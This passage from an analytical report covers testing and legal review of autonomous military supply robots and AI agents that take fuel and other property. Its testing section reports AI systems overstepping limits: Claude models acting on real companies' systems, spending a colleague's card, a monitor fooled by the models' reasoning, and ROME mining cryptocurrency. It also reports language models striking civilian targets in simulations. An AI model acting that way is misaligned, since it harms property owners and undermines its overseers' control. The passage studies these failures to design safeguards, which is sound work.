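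A separate constraint layer reduces the first problem because, as long as it controls the valve, it does not depend on the agent's sincerity. It reduces the second problem only where its designers foresaw the loophole. For example, the layer catches the three requests only because someone thought to include the running total *u*.

Some workshop participants also objected that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. This objection is weak when applied to the taking of property, because an owner loses nothing when an army never takes fuel unlawfully. Excessive caution is a more serious concern. According to the proceedings, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused a lawful target could endanger allies relying on it. A supply robot that refused lawful fuel could similarly leave a wounded soldier stranded.

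Another objection was that someone has to choose how the agent interprets the law. For takings, that choice determines, for example, whether diesel counts as "munitions of war" under Article 53. The army's lawyers should make the choice before deployment and record it. If a model interpreted the terms anew in each case, two robots might treat the same merchant differently.

Critics also worried that giving AI agents legal duties would draw attention away from their developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would themselves have a duty to ensure their agents follow the law. An army can build a constraint layer without settling this dispute, since existing law already holds the state and its commanders responsible.

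A model could read signs and documents, suggest who owns a tank and draft a request, while written rules determine the result. Kwik and colleagues propose a similar hybrid for targeting, with learned components for complex data and explicit rules for the legal tests, though they do not claim that it is feasible in practice. A model's guess that nobody owns a drum should lead at most to a referral. Otherwise, an enemy or a prankster could get the system to take a hospital's fuel by painting "free fuel" on the tank.

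### Terms that depend on context

Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US Military Academy, objects in *LAWS and the Law* that following the law of war is much harder than it looks. Schieman points to words such as "necessary", "reasonable" and "proportionate", whose meaning depends on the situation and on how a community uses them. A rule that requires "all reasonable precautions" can be strict or lax, depending on what "reasonable" means.

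He adds that nobody can apply the rules in isolation. The Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers understand as a ban on assassination, though a newcomer would not learn this from the sentence alone. Similarly, the Fourth Geneva Convention limits the taking of medical supplies, although Article 52 of the Regulations, read alone, appears to let an army requisition medicine.

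Schieman considers the reply that a machine need only act in accordance with the law, whether or not it represents the rules. He has some sympathy with this, but worries that a system trained on examples might learn only an approximation of the right rule. For example, it might learn to take from hospitals rarely instead of never, and an army could not rule this out.

Designers can also keep terms that depend on context, such as "reasonable", out of the machine's rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller contrasted "do the right thing" with an instruction not to kill more than five civilians, which a machine can follow by counting. In 2019, he expected AI to need numerical goals for the foreseeable future. Language models have since learned to follow instructions in words, but testers can still check compliance with a limit of 300 litres far more easily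 than with an instruction to take a reasonable amount.

People can therefore answer the contextual questions and give the machine something definite to check:

| Legal term | Question for a person | What the machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of the army of occupation | Does this patrol serve the occupation? | The patrol is on the commander's list |
| In proportion to the country's resources | How much can the district spare? | The total stays at or below *m* |
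| Requirements of the civilian population | How much must remain? | The stock stays at or above *c* |
| Imperatively demanded by the necessities of war | Is there really no other option? | A commander has approved this particular taking |

This does not make the terms easier to interpret. A commander may set *m* too high, or local conditions may change, so orders should expire quickly, and events such as a missed fuel delivery should suspend them. The layer should also refer to a human any situation its rules do not describe, such as a school that has begun treating the wounded.

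Ashley Deeks, a law professor quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, observed that programmers of lethal autonomous systems must encode all the applicable law because no human will step in between decision and attack. Schuller warned that limiting AI to easily quantified tasks could cancel its military advantage, which depends partly on speed. Losing speed is a serious problem for a weapon facing an incoming missile, but refuelling usually leaves more time, and a parked robot can often wait ten minutes for a human to answer.

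### A shortage of 600 litres

Suppose robotic vehicles guarding roads in an occupied district need another 600 litres of diesel. Four sources are within reach: an abandoned enemy army truck with 200 litres in its tank, a private filling station, a town council depot and a hospital's generator tank. The local commander has signed an order that lets the vehicles capture enemy military fuel and requisition up to 300 litres a day from the filling station at a fixed price. Other army vehicles have already taken 50 litres from the station today.

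The enemy truck's markings and registration match the enemy army's records. The truck is not a medical vehicle, and nothing suggests that the fuel came from a private owner. The commander's order establishes the intention to capture it. The layer permits the vehicles to take all 200 litres as booty of war, without payment, which leaves them 400 litres short.

At the filling station, the planner requests 400 litres. The total would be 50 + 400 = 450, above the maximum of 300, so the layer refuses and reports which condition failed. The planner then requests 250 litres, which brings the total to exactly 300. The station holds 1,800 litres, and local people need 1,500 before the next delivery. Taking 250 would leave 1,550, so the layer permits the request, though the vehicles are still 150 litres short. The army pays the owner or gives a receipt.

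**The council depot.** Municipal property counts as private, so the army has to requisition the depot's diesel. The commander's order does not cover the depot, and the layer has no figure for how much fuel the town needs. It refers the request for 150 litres to the commander, who calls the council. The depot holds 900 litres, and the town's buses and water pumps need 800 before the next delivery. The commander signs an order for 100 litres. The layer checks that 800 litres would remain and permits the requisition against payment or a receipt.

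The vehicles now need only 50 litres from the hospital tank, which holds 1,000. The layer refuses the request, rather than referring it, because *H* is true. The planner with a 100-point penalty would have taken the fuel.

| Source | Result | Amount taken | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy army truck | Permit | 200 litres | Booty of war |
| Private filling station | Refuse 400 litres, then permit 250 | 250 litres | The order's daily limit |
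| Town council depot | Refer, then permit 100 litres | 100 litres | No order at first, and civilian demand unknown |
| Hospital generator tank | Refuse | 0 litres | Protected medical stores |

The vehicles obtain 550 litres. For the remaining 50, the army can send a supply truck, shorten the patrol or leave one vehicle parked.

If the vehicles had lost contact with the commander, the referral would have ended in refusal, and the vehicles would have had 450 litres. The requisition rule would not have applied at the station or the depot if they had been outside occupied territory or if the conflict had been a civil war.

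## Testing whether the system keeps to the constraints

A robot will leave a hospital's generator fuel alone only if several parts of the system work. The constraint layer has to apply the requisition rule as written, the sensors and registers have to identify the tank as the hospital's, and the fuel valve has to stay shut without a permit. Testers therefore have three separate questions to answer:

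- Does the constraint layer implement the written rules?
- Does the system perceive the facts that those rules need?
- Can the rest of the system act around the layer?

Even if the layer's logic is flawless, the system will release the hospital's diesel if a camera misidentifies the tank as a merchant's. It could also release the diesel when the camera is accurate, if the planning software can open the valve without going through the layer.

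### Proving that the layer follows its rules

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. It suits a constraint layer because the layer is small and its rules are explicit. The formula for requisitioning fuel has eight conditions, each of which can be true, false or unknown, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A computer can check them all and confirm that the layer returns "permit" only when all eight conditions are true.

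Amounts in litres have too many possible values to list, so verification tools can use algebra to search for any that would let the army take more than an order allows. They would find some for the formula as written, because it doesn't require the requested amount *q* to be positive. Suppose an order allows 300 litres and a faulty planner requests −100. The request passes, and the running total *u* falls from 0 to −100. A later request for 400 litres brings the total to 300, so it passes too, and the robot takes 100 litres more than the order allows. Testers who tried only realistic requests might never discover this error. Adding the condition *q* > 0 prevents it.

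A related method, model checking, explores every possible sequence of events. It would detect the timing error that lets two robots check the same total before either has taken any fuel. It could also show whether a lost message or an expired order can lead to a permit.

These proofs do not show that the rules engineers give the tool are correct. If the lawyers forgot to include protection for relief consignments, the engineers could still prove that the layer follows the incomplete rules perfectly. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the engineers modelled it.

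Formal verification can prove that the layer refuses whenever *H*, the statement that the fuel belongs to a medical site or relief consignment, is set to true. It cannot prove that the system will set *H* correctly in front of a real hospital tank, because that depends on the light, the paint and the state of the property register. Engineers can sometimes prove limited facts about image recognition, for example that slightly brightening a particular photograph will not change the result. But they have no formula for what every hospital's fuel tank looks like, so they have to measure how often the system sets *H* correctly.

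### Recognition errors

Suppose a district has 2,000 fuel tanks, and 100 of them are protected because they belong to hospitals or relief organisations. A recogniser, the software that classifies each tank, is right 95% of the time for both protected and unprotected tanks.

| | Classified as protected | Classified as unprotected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected tanks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unprotected tanks | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
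| Total | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 |

The recogniser misses 5 protected tanks, and the layer could let robots take fuel from them if the other conditions held. It also makes the layer wrongly refuse fuel from 95 unprotected tanks. Unprotected tanks are so much more common that half of the 190 refusals are mistakes. Soldiers who notice this may stop trusting the refusals and look for ways to override them.

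Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the system. If 100 of 2,000 tanks are protected, a program that classifies every tank as unprotected will be right 95% of the time but miss all 100 protected tanks. Testers should report the error rates for protected and unprotected tanks separately.

Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A more cautious setting might miss only 1 protected tank but wrongly refuse 400 others. An "unknown" result eases this trade-off by letting the layer refer unclear cases to a person, but a commander cannot examine hundreds of referrals properly.

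The 95% figure is also uncertain. If testers calculated it from 100 protected tanks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. In a district with 100 protected tanks, the system would then miss roughly 2 to 11.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers run the whole system through 300 independent trials and see no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, *n* trials without a violation support a rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence, an approximation known as the rule of three.

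| Rate the testers want to rule out | Clean trials needed | Violations at that rate if a fleet makes 200 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 2 a day |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1 every 5 days |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1 every 50 days |

One violation in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. If engineers then fixed the fault, the testers would have to start counting again because the fixed system would be a new version.

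The choice of trials matters as much as the number of trials. If testers picked 300 tanks at random from the district, only about 15 would be protected. A recogniser that misses one protected tank in 20 would still have a 46% chance of classifying all 15 correctly. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of protected tanks, the testers would need to test it on about 300 protected tanks, three times as many as the district has.

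Both calculations assume that the test conditions match those in the field, and the sample-size calculation also assumes that one error does not make another more likely. In practice, errors cluster. If one charity marks all its clinics with an unfamiliar emblem, a recogniser that misreads one clinic's tank will probably misread them all. Running ten scenes 30 times each gives 300 trials, but these may provide little more evidence than ten, and ten trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 26%.

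A recogniser's average error rate on a test range may not hold in the field, where smoke or mud can cover labels. It would no longer apply if an enemy found a marking that fools the recogniser and painted it on every tank. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset covering every aspect of a military environment and that simulations cannot fully reproduce battle. They were writing about weapons and software that supports targeting decisions, but the problem is at least as serious for a robot that searches for supplies among civilian property.

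Testers should count different sites instead of repeated images of the same site, and report results for the worst conditions as well as the average. The army can also restrict the system to the conditions tested. If nobody has tested the recogniser at night, for example, the layer should refer every night-time request to a person.

### Tests of language models

The planning software in a resource-acquiring system may be a language model, and several researchers have tested how such models apply the law of war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied targeting decisions by GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional nations through 14 turns of an air conflict. Each turn, every nation could choose three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, divided equally among military targets, civilian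 targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as power stations. Each model completed 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The models chose dual-use targets far more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation, but such strikes can be lawful. Average expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Results differed more between models than between regions.

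Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human players for comparison, and its casualty figures were rough estimates from past attacks. The results show that these models sometimes chose plainly unlawful actions when nothing blocked them, but not how often a military system would do so. Because harm increased over time in the study, testers should check takings over long missions with repeated refusals. A planner might comply the first time a request is refused but try to get around the tenth refusal.

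A model can answer questions about the rules correctly and still violate them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American rules on the law of war, the use of force and military ethics. GPT-4o answered 95.4% correctly, although it had struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The tests differ in many ways, but the contrast is a good reason not to accept an exam score as evidence of lawful conduct.

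Newer models do better, though not perfectly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of situations, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three small models that could run on a laptop complied in only 31.0% to 38.5%, which matters because robots that lose radio contact may have to rely on a small model on board.

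These percentages are not directly comparable with Drinkall's, because the tasks and scoring differed. The three language models that scored legal compliance, using checklists from military lawyers, were also among the models tested, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. Models that identified more of the applicable legal constraints also tended to comply more often. This supports having a separate layer check the rules, because the planner may fail to identify a rule that applies.

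### Scenarios for resource-taking

Armies can also test systems against detailed scenarios. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), collects scenarios for discussing lethal autonomous weapons. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, it contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They are set in a fictional war between the states of Alpha and Beta and a fictional civil war between Alpha and an armed group.

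Each scenario in the compendium describes a mission, its targets and several ways to use an autonomous weapon. It also lists conditions that users can set to favourable, adverse or uncertain, followed by legal questions for users to answer themselves.

In one scenario, Alpha's forces must destroy a command post inside an industrial energy complex with storage tanks, toxic chemicals and civilian workers. Users can vary the quality of the intelligence, the risk to civilians, the industrial hazards and the weather. Each condition has three settings, which makes 81 versions. The legal questions cover identifying the command post and avoiding a chemical spill, among other things, but not whether Alpha may use the fuel. The compendium's list of key legal principles also omits pillage and requisition.

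It does include a blank template for new scenarios, which testers could adapt by replacing the target with a source of supplies. They would also need an expected result for each version, which the army's lawyers should set before the test. Some possible scenarios are:

| Scenario | Favourable version | Adverse version | Uncertain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot needs diesel from a depot in occupied territory | A merchant owns the fuel, and a valid order and all other conditions are met: permit | The tank supplies a clinic: refuse | Fire has destroyed the labels: refer |
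| Robots want water from a village well | Current figures show a surplus, and the army has authority to take it: permit | Displaced people have arrived, and no surplus remains: refuse | The figures are a month old: refer |
| A government robot needs a farmer's diesel in a civil war | National law allows the requisition, and an authorised officer has ordered it: permit | National law gives the force no such power: refuse | Lawyers have not established which law applies: refer |
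| An agent wants to run calculations on a company's server | The company freely agrees, and lawyers have approved the contract: permit | The server is in a neutral state, and the owner has not agreed: refuse | Nobody knows which country the server is in: refer, and do not use it meanwhile |

Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting with the baseline conditions and adding complexity gradually. For takings, this would help testers identify the cause of a failure. If a robot leaves clinic fuel alone in clear weather but takes it in fog, the fault is probably in the recogniser.

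Testers should also include missions with no lawful source of supplies. To pass, the system would have to stop and report that it could not continue. A planner that found a solution in every earlier test may respond differently when there is none.

### Looking for ways around the layer

Engineers should list every route by which the system can obtain a resource, including valves, payment accounts, network connections and other machines. Testers can then attack each route, for example by sending a command directly to the valve, forging a permit, splitting a large request into small ones or asking a second robot to take the fuel. They should also cut the power to the constraint layer and check that the valve stays shut. Such tests are necessary because systems can take resources without permission, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency.

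Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described more serious failures in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment online.

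Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence, it generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and concluded that the models were still pursuing their assigned tasks. It described their behaviour as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards continuing.

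In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. For a supply robot, this suggests that telling the planner exactly whose property is off limits may work better than reminding it that the village is real. But Mythos 5's behaviour shows why instructions alone are not enough.

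A case from Mythos 5's training is closer to taking resources. The model needed to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's payment card. It noted that using the card without clear authorisation could be financial misuse, but decided to proceed because it judged that it was in a "sandbox", an isolated test environment. That judgement was correct, but a planner that applied the same reasoning in a real town would spend someone else's money.

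Anthropic later built a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly describing the environment as simulated. Anthropic also warned that the software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment.

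Simulated tests can therefore make a planner look more or less dangerous than it is. It may take simulated fuel that it would leave alone if it identified the owner as real, or it may detect the test and behave better than it would in the field. If it has been trained to expect simulations, it may also mistake a real village for an exercise. Armies should apply the same rules on taking property in exercises and operations, so that a planner must follow them even when it classifies a situation as simulated.

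Simulations are still useful for finding faults cheaply, but some tests need real equipment. An army could fill tanks with its own fuel, label them as other people's property and see whether the robot takes any. Testers should first confirm that the robot cannot reach outside networks, real payment accounts or other people's fuel, because otherwise a mistake in the test setup could lead it to take property unlawfully.

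In these incidents, one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviewed records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. The monitor, like the model, had apparently accepted the explanation that everything was simulated. A constraint layer should therefore check the planner's requests against independent facts and ignore the planner's arguments for granting them.

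Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this severe. None of those tests had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A supply robot could easily face both at once, for example if it ran out of fuel it could lawfully use during a live exercise near a real village.

### When to test again

Test results apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use. Assaad and Dorsey warn that machine-learning systems can change after deployment and that operators can find new uses for them. They cite Project Maven, an American military video-analysis system that operators later adapted for targeting. Similarly, a unit might take software approved only for locating fuel merchants and connect it to a payment account.

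Technical changes that seem minor can also affect compliance. Li and colleagues compressed small language models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, which lets the models run on weaker computers. This cut one model's legal compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. An engineer who compresses a planner to fit it into a robot should therefore treat the compressed planner as a new version.

Different changes call for different tests:

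| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A rule or the constraint layer's code | Formal verification and all scenarios that the rule affects |
| A camera or the recogniser | Recognition trials, with enough protected objects |
| The planning model, including compression | Long missions, missions with no lawful source and attempts to bypass the layer |
| A new tool, account or network connection | Attempts to bypass the layer through the new route |
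| A new region, season or type of resource | Recognition trials and scenarios for the new conditions |

Routine inputs, such as a new order from the commander or today's stock figures, do not require further trials. The layer only has to check that they are valid and current.

When an update appears to make a system slightly less lawful, testers should run more trials before anyone dismisses the difference as chance. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible, and one without. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers the decision a mistake.

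Learning in the field is harder to manage because the system can change after every mission. If a robot like EATR learned to search dumpsters for fuel, 3,000 trials of the earlier version without a violation would not show how often the new version broke the rules.

The safest arrangement is to let machines collect examples in the field but keep their software fixed until engineers have tested an update. If the army lets the planner learn during operations, it should keep the recogniser and constraint layer fixed, so that the layer still refers any unfamiliar kind of source to a person. An unlawful taking or an attempt to bypass the layer should suspend the affected function until testers have found the cause. A sudden rise in recognition errors should do the same, even if nobody has changed the software, because conditions may no longer match those in the tests.

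## Carrying out the legal review

Testing can show how often a robot takes fuel that it should leave alone. Lawyers must then decide whether the state may field the robot, and under what conditions. They do this in a legal review, which a state conducts before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to check whether its use would be lawful.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This review must cover the Protocol and every other rule of international law that applies to the state. It can end in a ban or in approval, with or without conditions.

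Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the duty to conduct a legal review applies in peacetime as well as in war. It begins with the first study of a new system, though an early review need not be as thorough as a later one. A state that buys a system must conduct its own review, even if the seller or another army has already done one. Reviewers must consider human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war. They assess the system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

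A soldier who attached a siphon to a bomb-disposal robot and stole diesel with it would be misusing the robot. But taking fuel is an expected use of a robot built to find its own, and for a robot like EATR, that includes taking it from sources nobody has listed.

### Who has to conduct reviews

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I and must follow Article 36. The United States and Israel have not joined, so the duty would bind them only if it were also customary law.

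Supporters of a customary duty can point to the number of states that accepted the article and to a similar provision in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But few states seem to comply. Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The true number may be higher because governments often keep their reviews secret, but reviews that other states cannot see do little to establish a custom.

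The practice of states outside the treaty is especially important because the treaty does not require them to review weapons. Only two of them, the United States and Israel, are known to do so. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has called legal reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not called them a customary obligation. This is fairly strong evidence against a customary duty to conduct reviews.

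A duty to review could also follow from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. The ICRC and Buchan both take this view, but Buchan considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. A state would have to review a system before fielding it, rather than from the first study onward, and only against the law of war.

The narrower duty would cover most of the rules that matter for a robot that takes diesel, because the law of war governs pillage and requisition. It would cover less of what a software agent does. For example, an agent that copied a town's phone records would mainly raise privacy questions under human rights law.

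### Whether a supply robot is a means of warfare

Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". If an army wants to field an unarmed reconnaissance vehicle that finds and takes its own fuel, Article 36 requires a review only if the vehicle is one of the three.

An unarmed vehicle fitted with a fuel pump is not a weapon, since lawyers generally define weapons as instruments for conducting attacks. Mounting a machine gun on the vehicle would create a weapon system, but the fuel pump might still not be part of it, because the gun can fire without the pump. By contrast, the Netherlands and Switzerland have said that reviewers of a missile system need to consider its targeting sensor, which is an integral part of the system.

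Whether the vehicle is a "means of warfare" is harder to decide. Buchan uses a definition from Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out reviews for the British armed forces. It covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan reads this as including Lavender, Israeli software that suggests people as possible targets, but not software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. Finding fuel is more like navigation, because it helps a force move but not choose what to attack.

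The definition can also be read more broadly. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher who wrote about Article 36 on the ICRC's blog in 2022, observed that McClelland's approach included mine-clearance vehicles. If clearing a road counts because it lets tanks attack, finding fuel for the tanks might count too. But every fuel truck would then count as well, and the word "direct" would exclude very little.

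Klonowska wants states to review all "technologies of warfare" instead of concentrating on weapons. Most of the criteria she proposes do not fit supply robots, although the phrase appears to cover them. A robot that takes property clearly meets one criterion, that using the item could violate international law. The others are whether the item is integral to critical military decisions, whether it turns information into something commanders can act on, and whether the army intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities. These suit software that recommends targets, but a robot collecting diesel for a patrol in a quiet occupied district would probably fail at least the last one.

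The best argument for applying Article 36 to supply robots is that relying on them could be a method of warfare. Buchan defines a method as the general way an army uses a weapon or means, such as high-altitude bombing, as distinct from the particular tactics soldiers choose. An army would have adopted a general way of fighting if it sent out hundreds of robots without supply lines and expected them to take what they needed from the surrounding area, but not if it sent out a single vehicle with a hose.

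Whether a software agent must be reviewed as a weapon depends partly on the state. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that count some purely digital harm, such as disabling a network or deleting data, as an attack. If an agent could lock a company out of its server, these states might have to review it as a weapon. An agent that only ordered diesel online would not meet any definition of a weapon.

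In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja advise states against deciding the matter by these labels and warn that a narrow or legalistic approach may limit the usefulness of reviews. They recommend looking at what a system does, asking whether international law regulates those functions "in any way", and checking that the system can comply. A state can do this as a matter of policy even if Article 36 does not require it. This would clearly cover a robot that takes fuel, because international law regulates the taking of property in detail.

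### Functional review

A functional review examines each machine function the law regulates, not only the weapon's physical effects. Goussac and Liivoja credit the approach to Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force. His own version, which he described in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), is narrower.

According to Copeland, a traditional review has four steps. Lawyers decide whether the item needs a review, look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts it, apply the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and apply any national policy. A fuel-gathering robot would easily pass the second and third steps, because no treaty bans pumps and a pump does not normally injure anyone.

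Traditional reviews do not usually examine targeting rules, because commanders and soldiers apply those rules when they use the weapon. If software selects the targets, reviewers must check whether the software can comply. Copeland therefore adds a step for functions governed by the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. In this step, reviewers identify the rules for each function, the standard of compliance and the setting in which the machine will operate. They then examine performance data, assess the legal risks, and determine how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it.

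His reason for adding the step applies equally to property. Armies have relied on quartermasters and foraging parties to tell a merchant's diesel from a hospital's. If a robot is to make that distinction instead, reviewers should check that it can, just as they would check that a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. Article 36 also refers to any applicable rule of international law, not just the rules on attacks.

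There are also reasons to limit functional reviews to targeting. Few states have experienced reviewers, and reviewing diesel pumps would leave them less time for missiles. Wrongly taking fuel, unlike killing someone, can be remedied by compensating the owner. Whether a requisition is lawful also depends on local facts, such as how much fuel a village needs, that a lawyer in the capital cannot know in advance.

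The last objection applies equally to targeting, since proportionality depends on who is near the target. To address this, Copeland proposes testing the function in realistic scenarios to find out where it works, which would suit takings too. Compensation is also a poor remedy if a robot drains a hospital's generator and patients die.

The shortage of reviewers is a more serious problem, but a state can limit the work by extending functional review only to systems that choose what to take. A robot that delivers its own army's ammunition would not need that review. With that limit, the case for including property and environmental rules is stronger than the case against.

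### From description to decision

Suppose a state that has joined Additional Protocol I wants to field a patrol robot that can pump diesel and water. The state expects to use the robot on the battlefield and in occupied territory.

The reviewers start by describing the function. They need to know everything the robot can physically take, not only what the manufacturer advertises. Their description should cover its pump, hose fittings, payment account and links to other machines. It should also state which decisions the robot makes itself, such as identifying a tank's owner, and which it leaves to a person.

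They then list the rules for each function:

| What the robot does | Main rules to check |
|---|---|
| Pumps diesel from enemy army vehicles | Booty of war; protection of medical vehicles |
| Pumps diesel from private or municipal tanks in occupied territory | Ban on pillage; conditions for requisition; protection of hospital stores and relief supplies |
| Pumps water from wells | Property rules; protection of objects civilians need to survive; constant care; environmental limits |
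| Photographs homes and records who owns each tank | Privacy under human rights law |

Next they examine the test evidence. Buchan thinks lawyers need to know the technology well enough to understand the results, though they do not have to be engineers. They may also need to consult the manufacturer. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies often hold extensive performance data, but contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it.

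Reviewers cannot rely on good results alone if nobody can explain them. Buchan warns that compliance may then be "more luck than judgement". He adds that a system may have learned from biased or limited data, may change its behaviour as it learns, or may be vulnerable to hackers. He expects the technical experts to satisfy the reviewers on these points. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict the system to stable surroundings, require direct human control or reject it.

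No treaty specifies an acceptable error rate for recognising protected fuel. If the robot missed some hospital and relief tanks in tests, the reviewers could require a second safeguard that does not depend on the camera, such as a map of every known hospital and relief depot. This would be more effective than asking for a better camera, because the robot would then take protected fuel only if the camera and the map were both wrong.

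The reviewers should decide on each function separately, because a single verdict on the whole robot would either ban a useful function or allow an unlawful one. For this robot, they might approve taking diesel from enemy army trucks, approve requisitions under strict conditions, and refuse to let it pump water because the army has no reliable figures on local wells.

Goussac and Liivoja explain that decision-makers consider technical, ethical and strategic advice as well as the legal review, and may reject a lawful system. But a finding that the expected use is unlawful should override any advice in favour of it.

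### Conditions on the approval

Buchan gives the example of an armed vehicle that can tell soldiers from civilians when it drives slowly on stable ground in good weather, but is much less accurate at high speed in bad weather. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable conditions. Australia's guide also lets reviewers find a weapon generally lawful, subject to stated "employment considerations".

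No published review contains conditions for a resource-acquiring system, but the approval for the patrol robot might read:

1. The robot takes nothing from a private or municipal owner unless the commander of that locality has signed an order. The order names the commander, the source, the goods, the maximum amount and the dates.
2. The robot requisitions goods only in places that headquarters has recorded as occupied by its own state.
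3. The robot takes nothing from medical sites, medical vehicles or relief supplies. No commander may waive this condition.
4. The robot captures fuel only from the kinds of enemy military equipment listed in its orders.
5. The robot does not start pumping requisitioned fuel unless the army can pay on the spot or give a receipt that a named office will honour.
6. If the robot cannot identify the owner, it refers the request to a person and leaves the fuel where it is.
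7. The robot operates its pump only in the light and weather in which testers have tried it.
8. The water pump stays disconnected until the reviewers have approved its use.

The first condition applies Article 52 of the Hague Regulations, while the third goes further than the rules on medical supplies require.

The army should build as many of these conditions as possible into the machine, because a tired soldier may forget a checklist. Buchan quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who describes approvals that depend on "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". For example, engineers could fit a nozzle that connects only to military fuel tanks, so that a robot approved solely to capture enemy fuel could not drain a family car.

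Governments usually keep legal reviews confidential to protect military secrets. They could still publish most of these conditions without revealing anything about a robot's armour or sensors. A farmer who knew that a robot needed a signed order could ask to see one.

### When a system needs a new review

Under Article 36, states have to review only "new" systems. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes new when it undergoes a material change. Turning software that defends an army's own network into software that pursues the enemy on other networks would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. A new review is also necessary when a state's legal obligations change, such as when it joins a treaty.

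Australia's guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service. Copeland likewise describes three stages: informing designers of the law, deciding whether the system is lawful, and monitoring it in use. Buchan does not think Article 36 requires continuous review. Monitoring is sensible for a robot that learns or receives frequent updates, even if the treaty does not require it, because many small changes can add up to a material one.

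For the patrol robot, the approval could require a new review if:

- engineers give it a new way to take things, such as a cutting tool or a payment account
- the army wants to use it for another resource or in another kind of conflict
- the army wants to let its planning software learn during operations
- its error rate rises above the rate that the reviewers accepted
- an unlawful taking reveals a fault that the tests missed.

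A new order from the commander would not trigger a review. A routine software update would trigger one only if the system performed worse when retested.

### How national procedures differ

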